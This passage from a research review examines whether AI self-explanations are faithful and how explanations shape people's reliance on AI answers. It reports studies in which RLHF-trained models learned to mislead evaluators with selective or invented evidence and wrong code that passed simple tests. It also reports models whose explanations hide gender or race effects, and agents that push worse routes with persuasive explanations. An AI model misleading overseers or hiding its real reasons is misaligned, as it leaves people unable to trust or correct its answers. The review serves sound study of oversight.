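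Hint tests are also limited in practice because they measure something only when the model follows the hint. As models get better at resisting hints, there are fewer cases to examine, and a good score may mean only that the hints were too crude.

### Using an explanation to predict the model

Simulatability tests avoid this problem. They ask how well someone who has read a model's explanation can predict what the model will do on other inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran such a test as follows:

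1. A model judges a case, such as whether an employee is likely to leave, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case, the answer to it and the new case. It predicts how the first model will answer the new case.
4. The predictor also makes a prediction with the explanation in front of it.
5. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers score both predictions.

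The basic result is the gain in the predictor's accuracy. Because an already accurate predictor has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without the explanations and about 82% with them. The explanations removed 9.5 of the 27.5 percentage points of error, a normalised gain of about 35%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

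The study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases. Six of the seven datasets concerned heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover and bank marketing, and the seventh contained dilemmas for self-driving cars. In the first six, each new case was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features. Earlier tests often changed one feature artificially, which can produce combinations that don't occur in the data, such as an executive on an entry-level salary.

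Explanations from all 18 models helped. These are some of the results, with the last column giving the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
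| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models did worst, but above a modest size, there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, which is very small by current standards, had the highest normalised gain, at 36.5%. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently on different tries can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen 3 32B, someone who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8%, but the explanations achieved less than half of that.

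To test whether the explanations reveal anything about the particular model or whether any sensible explanation would help, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasized her low pay for her age and education. The new case described a similar woman with more education who had been there longer. GPT-5.2 predicted that this woman would stay, and Claude predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both models' new answers right when they saw each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

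Over the whole dataset the difference was much smaller. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with explanations borrowed from other models. The advantage ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across the five families. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, and the advantage was consistent enough to support that. But most of the benefit came from reasons another model could have supplied. These models mostly rely on plausible factors, so plausible explanations predict their behaviour fairly well.

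For the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for the user helped predictors more than the models' own thinking did, and were shorter, averaging 135 words compared with 722. The researchers suggest this is because the models were prompted to explain which factors mattered, whereas predictors reading the thinking had to find those factors themselves.

### When every predictor is wrong

The normalised gain varied widely between subjects, averaging 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the self-driving car dilemmas, where several small models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so predictors would have done better without its explanations.

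One dilemma involved a car whose brakes had failed. If it continued ahead, it would hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerved, it would kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, killing the four men instead of the four women. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same switch after giving a similar explanation. Many readers would accept the principle of not swerving, but neither model followed it once the genders were swapped.

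In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Its long explanation gave her occupation as the main factor and described the pay gap between men and women, but never mentioned race or marital status. When the woman was instead Black and divorced, the model predicted that she earned less. Both features changed at once, so the case doesn't show whether race, marital status or both affected the prediction.

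Mayne and colleagues conclude that the failures mostly reflect how hard it is to put the use of ordinary, relevant factors into words. The examples above suggest that models hide social bias behind respectable reasons, but in the income data, changing education or occupation made it more likely that every predictor would be wrong, while changing race, sex or age did not. In the breast cancer data, the worst feature was whether the patient had received radiation therapy. If Mayne and colleagues are right, a preference for familiar reasons accounts for only some unfaithful explanations.

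Every predictor was wrong for about 15% of Qwen 3 0.6B's explanations, compared with around 7% for the strongest models. These figures measure how often a careful reader of the explanation would have formed a wrong expectation. They don't measure how often the explanation caused the error, because the predictors might have been wrong without it.

The study also measured the normalised gain throughout Olmo 3's training. It stayed flat or fell while the model learned to continue text, then generally rose during later training, which included preference training. This seems to contradict the worry that preference training makes explanations less faithful, but the test did not single out decisions that rested on unusual factors. As in the loan example, explanations of those decisions could get worse even while the average rises.

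### Human readers gain more confidence than accuracy

The predictors in that study were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 people. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

Language models wrote some of the follow-ups. Others were controlled changes based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, such as being relevant and giving the right amount of information. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?", and "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?"

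With the explanation, people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. By Mayne and colleagues' formula, that is a normalised gain of about 5%, though the model and questions differed from theirs. Accuracy rose by six percentage points when the follow-up question added background facts, but fell by two when GPT-3.5 had written the question.

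When language models took the same kind of test as judges, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions people also answered, the judge made the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time. A developer who tests explanations only on language models could therefore greatly overestimate how much the explanations help people.

The participants' comments help explain the small gain. Participants did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question, such as who qualifies for free school lunches. They did badly when it included a convincing detail that didn't determine the model's next answer. Hong and Roth give the example of an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to conclude that the model would call police work dangerous. The sample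 was small, and a gain of two points could easily be noise. The rise in confidence was much larger, and is more worrying if the same readers go on to accept wrong answers.

### Training models to give their real reasons

Nobody can write out the correct explanations for a model to imitate, because the right explanation depends on what that model does. Researchers can still discover which parts of an input matter by changing them. Doi and colleagues used this to build training data for two older models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B. For each sentence, they hid one word at a time and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell:

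influence of a word = Pr(answer | full sentence) − Pr(answer | sentence without the word)

They then trained the model to base its explanation on the most influential word, in one of three styles. An explanation passed the test if making the edit it implied changed the model's answer. These are the results for Tulu-2 13B on judging whether short online posts were positive or negative:

| Style | Explanation for "I hate waking up early" | Passed before training | Passed after training |
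|---|---|---|---|
| Name the key word | "hate" | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Hide the key word | "I ___ waking up early." | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Reverse the answer | "I love waking up early." | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Scores improved in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. Training on the correct answers to the tasks had little benefit, so practice at the task was not the cause. The improvement also carried over between styles. A model that had only learned to name key words got better at hiding them and at rewriting sentences to reverse its answer. Naming key words was also the only style in which training reliably improved scores on other tasks, by 7.2 percentage points for comparing pairs of sentences and 4.4 for sorting news by topic.

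The scores after training still look low, but the test is hard to pass. Editing a single word often doesn't change an answer, so a model can correctly name its most important word and still fail. For the same reason, even the explanations that the researchers built for training passed only about 30% of the time in the first two styles and 44% in the third.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object to this whole family of tests. Language models may react to a missing comma, give different answers on different runs, or still detect a sentiment after every emotional word is removed. An answer can therefore change, or stay the same, for reasons that have little to do with the explanation. This is a good argument against trusting a single edit, but a weaker one against averages over thousands of cases, especially when researchers also measure how consistent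 the model is, as Mayne and colleagues did for two of their models.

A more direct method is to reward faithfulness during training. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and checked whether the model's decision changed. For example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and decides that he wanted to be helpful. If inserting "secretly" before "stayed late" changes that decision, the model's explanation should mention the secrecy. The model earned a reward for mentioning an insertion that had changed its decision, or for leaving out one that hadn't. Both cases were equally common, so always mentioning the insertion would have earned the reward only half the time.

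Unlike a rater's approval, this reward depends on the model's behaviour as well as its text. A strange reason gets the same reward as a familiar one if it affected the model's behaviour. Before training, there was almost no correlation between what influenced Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and what their explanations mentioned. After training, the correlation for users' opinions was 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, and for inserted words it was 0.536 and 0.404.

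Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became fairly good at this but still didn't mention the influence in their ordinary explanations, so being able to identify an influence is evidently not enough to make a model report it unasked.

Training on inserted words transferred only weakly to users' opinions in Llama (a correlation of 0.178) and not clearly in Qwen. Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions mattered, so some of the improvement may have come from the models' decisions shifting to match those records more closely. Explanations also got shorter, especially when the model mentioned no influence, and the researchers warn that this could remove context people need for oversight. Neither this study nor Doi and colleagues' tested the explanations on human readers, so it remains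 unclear how plausible or useful the more faithful ones are.

### Supporting an answer or revealing the model

Some researchers reply that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues come close to this position. They describe self-explanations as highly plausible and questionably faithful, but potentially "actionable", meaning they can help people make better decisions. They propose that people treat these explanations as arguments to evaluate instead of accounts of how the model reached its answer. A medical system, for instance, could list the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Yet Herrewijnen and colleagues also state that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

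Whether those two claims conflict depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation meant to support an answer succeeds if its claims are true, include the important evidence on both sides, and give good grounds for the conclusion, regardless of how the model reached it. For example, a doctor who reads that a scan shows a fracture can look at the scan. If the fracture is there, the explanation succeeds even if the model relied on something else.

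An explanation meant to show how a model works has to be faithful, because people use it to predict what the system will do next. An applicant uses it to decide what to change before she applies again, an auditor to look for discrimination, and an engineer to find the cause of a fault. An explanation misleads all of them if it cites a fact that played no part in the decision, even if that fact is true and relevant.

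The same sentence can help one reader and mislead another. "She missed two payments last year" gives a loan officer a fact to check before deciding on the loan. If the officer also takes it as the system's reason, she may assume that the system will approve similar applicants who paid on time. That conclusion needs different evidence, but the wording doesn't show that. A bank could reduce the risk by listing the evidence for the refusal on one line and, on another, the changes that would have reversed it when the bank tested them.

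## When do explanations lead people to accept wrong answers?

Hong and Roth's participants gained far more confidence than accuracy. This is harmful if people like them then follow an AI system when it is wrong. Explanations often make people follow the system more, and this tends to include its wrong answers unless something exposes the error. The exceptions mostly involve readers who know enough to check the answer, or explanations whose faults are easy to see.

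### The first experiments

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. The study tested researchers' hope that explanations would let people combine their own judgment with an AI's and do better than either alone. About 1,600 people either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered reasoning questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. In earlier studies, the AI had been more accurate than the people, so anything that made them follow it more could raise their scores. People with AI help sometimes did better than both the AI and people working alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement.

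Simple, transparent models didn't solve the problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people, most of whom estimated the prices of New York apartments. A model that used either two or eight features suggested a price, and only some participants could see how much weight it gave each feature. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they followed it no more closely than others did. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as the price it gave a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload, since people busy with the weights may not stop to think how odd the apartment is.

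This result is a problem for judging explanations by simulatability alone, because a person can predict exactly what a model will do and still fail to notice when it makes a mistake.

Explanations can also make people reject AI advice more often without helping them tell which advice is wrong. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender instead of task-relevant factors. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

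### What fluent text adds

Most of these early explanations were highlighted words or tables of numbers. A language model can write a paragraph that reads like a colleague's advice, and a developer can choose how persuasive to make it. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how such explanations affect people's decisions. They asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw the facts of each case and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw nothing else, and the rest also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

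The researchers registered three predictions before they collected the data. Only one received any support.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy will fall as explanations become more persuasive. | No significant difference between the four groups |
| People will follow the AI more as explanations become more persuasive. | People followed it more with neutral explanations than with none, but not more still as persuasion increased. |
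| People's confidence will match their accuracy less well with persuasive explanations. | No evidence of a difference |

The extremely persuasive explanations may have sounded too pushy, since they included exaggerated and manipulative language. A neutral paragraph was enough to make people rely on the AI more.

Relying more on a system that is usually right should raise accuracy, unless people accept enough extra wrong predictions to cancel the gain. If an AI is right 70% of the time, accepting its right predictions 3 percentage points more often and its wrong ones 7 points more often would leave accuracy unchanged. Even if both acceptance rates rose by 5 points, accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which an experiment with 40 people per group could easily miss. Marusich and colleagues analyzed right and wrong predictions separately and found that acceptance of wrong ones had risen at least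 as much as acceptance of right ones. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the three registered tests.

Other unplanned comparisons also gave little reason to favour persuasive explanations. People took longer to decide after reading an extremely persuasive explanation, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared. About 30% of participants who saw no explanation or a neutral one were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who read a persuasive one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

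Longer explanations can also make people too confident in a model's answers. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, people read a model's answers to questions and judged how likely each one was to be correct. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. Their estimates came closer to the model's actual accuracy when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model was. A brief statement of uncertainty can therefore help readers more than another paragraph of reasons, but training for short answers can make a model sound more certain, as Lamparth and colleagues' experiment with a length penalty showed.

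Sources seem to affect reliance differently from explanations. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, using a think-aloud study of 16 people, then a preregistered experiment with 308. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation was inconsistent. Readers can use sources to check an answer, and inconsistencies give them a reason to check it.

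### Which flaws do readers notice?

Contradictions are among the easier flaws to see. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared them with other flaws in explanations of moral judgments. Each of 800 people saw an image, a short description of a situation, and a model's reasons for calling the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers made flawed explanations from sound ones by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7.

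| Explanation | Said it had an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Even when an explanation was sound, 15.5% of readers saw an error in it. A missing step raised that figure by only about 24 percentage points, compared with 54 for a contradiction. The participants had just been asked to look for an error, so people who read an explanation for their own purposes, without that reminder, may notice even less.

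Readers who missed a flaw gave the judgment almost the same ratings as people who saw no flaw. Their average trust was 3.12, against 1.99 for readers who spotted one. Noticing the flaw may not be what lowered trust, because people who already disagreed with a judgment may have searched harder for mistakes. Park and colleagues did find that people who agreed more with the verdict reported fewer errors.

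Some missing steps may have been too obvious to state. Omissions are more serious when the reader has no way of knowing about them, such as the car that the bank left out of its letter. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the explanations the researchers examined that six models had written without any tampering.

Tone affected how closely people seemed to read. The researchers reworded the explanations with hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", or with confident phrases such as "without doubt". Of the people who read hedged explanations, 50.4% reported an error, compared with 47.0% for the original wording and 40.5% for the confident version. These averages appear to include explanations without flaws, so some of the drop could reflect fewer false alarms. But the effect looked largest for missing steps, which were already the hardest to spot. Tone made no significant difference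 to agreement or trust, so a developer who only asked users how much they trusted the system would have missed its effect on error reporting.

Using models as checkers doesn't remove the problem. In tests, six models spotted 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of missing steps. Prompting the checker to look for omissions raised their detection to 90%, but it then also found fault with half of the sound explanations.

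### When training makes errors harder to catch

Preference training can favour the mistakes that readers are more likely to overlook. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems, both before and after the model's preference training. The evaluators had three to ten minutes for each one, and the researchers knew which answers were correct.

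Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. Overreliance, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points for questions about passages and by 18.3 points for programs.

When answering questions about passages, the trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but false. Their wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that evaluators wrote. The models learned this without being told to deceive anyone, because the reward depended on approval, and an error that an evaluator misses earns as much approval as a correct answer.

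The models were small and the time limits short, so the exact figures may not apply to newer systems or more patient readers. Time limits are realistic, however, for the paid raters who supply preference data and for anyone who oversees many answers a day. The experiment also tested whole answers rather than explanations alone, but much of the persuasion took place in the explanations, which are often nearly all a reader has to judge by.

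Kirchner and colleagues rewarded correct solutions and trained a separate model to catch convincing errors. Wen and colleagues did not train against such a checker, so their models' wrong answers could pass whenever the evaluators missed the errors.

### Doctors and lay people

A reader who knows the subject should be harder to mislead. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

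The lay people each looked at 12 photographs of marks on the skin and decided whether each mark was a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They judged every photograph both with and without help from an AI system, which was right about 10 of the 12. Everyone saw the system's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, some saw similar images, and some read an explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how their accuracy changed with AI help, in percentage points.

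| What came with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations did the most good when the AI was right and the most harm when it was wrong. Overall they came out ahead, though the differences in final accuracy between the four kinds of help were not statistically significant. They came out ahead because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If people responded in the same way to a less accurate system, one that was right in a share *p* of cases, the two would balance when

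4.8*p* = 6.5(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* ≈ 0.58. Below that accuracy, lay people would do better without the written explanation.

Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. Most of the lay people's improvement came from recognising harmless moles, but missing a melanoma is usually much worse than worrying about a harmless mole.

The quality of the written explanations seemed to matter less than it should have. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, poor written explanations still helped lay people more than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images did. The written explanations rarely contained made-up details; more often, they applied real medical criteria to features that were only partly present. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between its two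 halves. A lay reader could see some asymmetry in the photograph and feel that it confirmed the explanation.

The physicians had the harder task of looking at photographs of various skin diseases and typing in their own diagnoses. With AI help, their first choice was right about 21 percentage points more often, and wrong predictions barely affected their accuracy. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience to the AI's errors. However, the physicians' first choice had been right in only 11.5% of cases without help, so there were few correct diagnoses that a wrong prediction could have changed.

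A comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians, is better evidence that expertise protects people. The students followed the AI more than the physicians did, and a larger share of them were right only when the AI was right. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, suggests in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that this might be because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the same explanation to form an initial opinion.

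Written explanations were also the least helpful kind for the physicians' accuracy, although the difference from a bare prediction could have been due to chance. But they brought the physicians' confidence more in line with their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI help. A doctor who can tell when she is likely to be wrong can ask for a second opinion, so this benefit may matter even if her first answer doesn't improve.

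Explanations designed around how specialists work can also make them more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) compared the diagnoses 76 participants made when they saw only an AI's predictions with those they made when they also saw explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, which is a counterexample to the idea that explanations only increase compliance. The improvement was unrelated to how experienced the dermatologists were, but all of them knew far more about the subject than a lay person.

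### When nobody can check the answer

Expertise seems to help less when the decision is a matter of judgment. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. They asked 72 experts and 156 community volunteers to decide which of 48 real global health proposals should advance to the next round. Some worked unaided, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some also read its reasons.

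The rubric included both objective criteria, which facts in the proposal could settle, and subjective ones. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, reading the reasons made no significant difference to how often people followed the recommendation. When the grounds were subjective, people who had read the reasons followed it 12 percentage points more often. Readers can check a factual claim against the proposal much more easily than they can show that a well-written opinion is wrong.

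Experts and volunteers responded in much the same way. This doesn't necessarily contradict the skin disease study, because the experts here were MIT Solve's staff, sponsors and reviewers, who knew how the programme worked but were not necessarily specialists in the health problems the proposals addressed. Even a specialist would have had no established answer to check an opinion about a new idea against.

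*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper by the same team based on 3,002 decisions, reported that screeners with AI help, with or without reasons, did better than people working alone. Adding reasons made screeners follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions, and may have led them to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential.

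A later version of the research, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), is more critical of explanations. It reports that recommendations improved decisions when people saw them alone, but not when they came with reasons. People who read the reasons rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and were less likely to override the AI when it was wrong. The two versions differ on whether recommendations with reasons beat having no AI at all, but in both, adding reasons did not improve on the recommendation alone. "Wrong" here means that the panel disagreed, and panels can also misjudge new ideas.

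### Good practice can mislead

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, argue that designers can mislead people by using research on what people want from explanations, which was meant to make AI systems easier to understand. They focus on findings that Miller's survey made influential, such as that people like comparisons, accept partial explanations, pay little attention to statistics and expect explanations to be social. Readers who don't expect a complete explanation, for instance, may not wonder what is missing.

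In a test of this argument, 50 people saw maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time. They chose a route, received a recommendation from an AI agent and then chose again. The agents usually promoted a slower route, as a navigation company might if a shop paid it to send drivers past. The agents gave no real justification, but each presented its recommendation in a different style.

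| Style of explanation | How often people switched | Chose to install this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long, true but uninformative | Over 43% | 40% |
| Comparison with selected alternatives | Over 43% | 38% |
| Statistical | 15% | 6% |
| Friendly and flattering | 18% | 4% |

Overall, 88% of participants changed their choice at least once. At least as worrying, the two agents that misled people most were also the two that most people wanted installed in their cars. A company that selected explanations by popularity would have kept the most misleading ones.

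The most popular style was the long one. It contained no false statements, but it discussed things like traffic lights and topography in general terms without saying how they affected the routes. So neither brevity nor truthfulness is enough to prevent this kind of error. The comparison style worked by leaving out the routes that would have made the recommendation look bad, much as an explanation of Fok and Weld's maze could show the path to only one exit.

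Some of the switching may have been reasonable. The map showed travel times but not driving conditions, so people might have assumed that a system that mentioned traffic lights had information the map lacked. The study was also small, and it had no comparison group that chose twice without advice.

The researchers then built a plainer agent that also recommended a worse route, but gave no reasons and listed all the routes in a table, ranked by speed. People switched 10.7% of the time. The drop probably came partly from removing the persuasive text and partly from showing the evidence against the recommendation beside it. Masters and colleagues suggest that AI systems should, where possible, present information without making recommendations. That would suit a choice between three routes, but a patient who asks whether a mole is dangerous usually wants an answer.

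### Making people think first

Another response is to change what people must do before accepting an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that explanations often fail because people rely on quick rules of thumb, such as assuming that any system that explains itself is competent. They borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where it means interrupting a doctor's routine so that the doctor stops to think.

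In their experiment, 199 people had to make meals lower in carbohydrates by replacing an ingredient, sometimes with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers compared ordinary explanations with three designs that got in the way of automatic acceptance:

- People decided for themselves, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
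- People had to wait before the suggestion appeared.

Together, the three designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but they did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. This is not very surprising, since AI advice appeals to people largely because it saves effort, and these designs make them do some of the work anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues' later account suggests a different remedy, which is to make answers easier to check instead of slower to accept. A system could do both by asking for the user's own answer and then showing a source that settles any disagreement.

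The poor ratings suggest a risk in preference training. If developers let users choose between an assistant that asks "What do you think?" and one that gives a fluent answer at once, users will probably choose the fluent one, even if they make fewer mistakes with the other.

The skin disease study also compared participants who judged each photograph before seeing the AI's prediction with participants who saw the prediction first. In most groups, the share of people who were right only when the AI was right was larger when the prediction came first. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, in the group that read written explanations, but with 153 physicians spread over eight groups, that is a difference of about three or four people. Once participants had gone through both steps, overall accuracy was about the same in either order. These results therefore support asking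 people first more as a way to preserve independent judgment than as a way to raise accuracy.

To benefit from thinking first, people also need relevant knowledge. Lay people who were right only when the AI was right had scored 65.8% without help, compared with 72.5% for the others. Part of this gap comes from the definition, because people who are better at the task are more likely to get at least one photograph right despite a wrong prediction. Still, a doctor can use a pause to remember a disease she has seen before, while someone who has never learned to recognise melanoma may just spend longer looking at the photograph.

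Gentler measures have had mixed results. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which people answered law school reasoning questions with help from a language model. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to make people's reliance on the model more appropriate, while other measures could reduce overreliance but slowed decisions. In earlier work, Marusich's team found that people decided more accurately when they saw how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw the prediction alone. Telling people when to be careful may take them less effort than making them careful every time, if the system tends to be more uncertain when it is wrong.

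### From online tasks to professional work

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and the participants had little to lose. A physician is responsible for the diagnoses she signs, so she may check more carefully than someone paid a few dollars to classify photographs. But she may also have 30 other patients that day, which would make her check less carefully. Short tasks can't show which effect is stronger.

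Experiments also remove information that professionals use to catch errors. The physicians in the skin disease study saw only a photograph. In a clinic, they could have examined the patient, asked how long the mark had been there and looked at earlier records. Professionals should find it easier to spot a wrong explanation when they can compare it with several independent sources. At work, however, an AI system may also summarise those records, so its mistakes could appear in both the explanation and the evidence.

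Errors were also unusually common in the experiments. The lay people looking at skin photographs saw two wrong predictions in 12. Marusich and colleagues' participants saw about three in 10, and they learned after every case whether they had been right. Someone who uses a system that errs once in 200 cases, and who rarely learns the outcome, has much less reason to stay alert and much less chance to learn what its errors look like.

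Over months, people can learn a system's weaknesses or lose the skills they need to notice them. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a review of how companies develop new products, raises the possibility that if AI systems take over the work junior staff used to learn from, a company could end up with people who are good at using the output but can't tell when it is wrong. The company might not find out until it faced a new kind of problem. In most of the experiments, people had learned what they knew about the task without the AI being tested. The physicians in the skin disease study, for example, had trained on patients and textbooks. Doctors who learn dermatology from explanations like those in the study may be less able to resist wrong ones.

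## What changes when explanations are fitted to one person?

A doctor and a patient may need different explanations of the same diagnosis, and so may two patients. A developer can fit an explanation to one reader by rewording it, by choosing which of the model's reasons to show, or by changing how important each reason seems. Rewording can leave the reasons intact, but the other two methods can hide the reasons that mattered most to the model's output. As an explanation gets closer to what its reader already thinks, it becomes less likely to include a reason that would make them reconsider.

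### Showing the reasons people find relevant

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used people's judgments of relevance to filter an AI's reasons. A model predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative, and LIME highlighted the ten words that seemed to influence each prediction most. Some of these words, such as "this" and "to", would make little sense to a reader as reasons, so the researchers greyed out the words they expected the reader to consider irrelevant.

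In the first study, 118 people judged 20 reviews, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. A control group saw all the words the AI had highlighted. The others first went through ten sample reviews, where some wrote down the words that mattered to them and some agreed or disagreed with the AI's highlights. A small statistical model then predicted which words each of them would find relevant in new reviews.

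This personal filter made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, agreement with the AI or overreliance. People with the filter did find the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but they also found the task more mentally demanding.

People were poor at listing what mattered to them. Those who wrote down their own words gave 11 on average, while those who responded to the AI's highlights approved 52. The ten words people wrote down most often were all favourable, such as "masterpiece" and "great". With so little to learn from, the filter often greyed out useful words like "best".

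The second study had 161 participants and replaced the personal filters with a single shared one, based on the majority view of the people who had responded to the AI's highlights. Some participants saw a random selection of reviews, again with the AI wrong about half of them. These are their results:

| | All words highlighted | Irrelevant words greyed out |
|---|---|---|
| Decided correctly | 74.6% | 81.8% |
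| Agreed with the AI | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Accepted wrong predictions (overreliance) | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Rejected right predictions (underreliance) | 6.4% | 4.9% |

The last row follows from the others, because half of the predictions were right. With the filter, people caught more errors and still accepted slightly more of the right predictions, so it didn't just make them more sceptical. The filter probably helped by removing misleading highlights. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that pointed to the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. The gain would be smaller in ordinary use, because the model's actual accuracy was about 85%. If people accepted right and wrong predictions at the same rates as in the study, their accuracy would rise by about 3 percentage points instead of 7.

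The studies also used different reviews, so they don't establish that a shared filter works better than a personal one. When Lai and colleagues tried the shared filter on the 20 reviews from the first study, it didn't significantly improve decisions either. They never tried the personal filters on random reviews.

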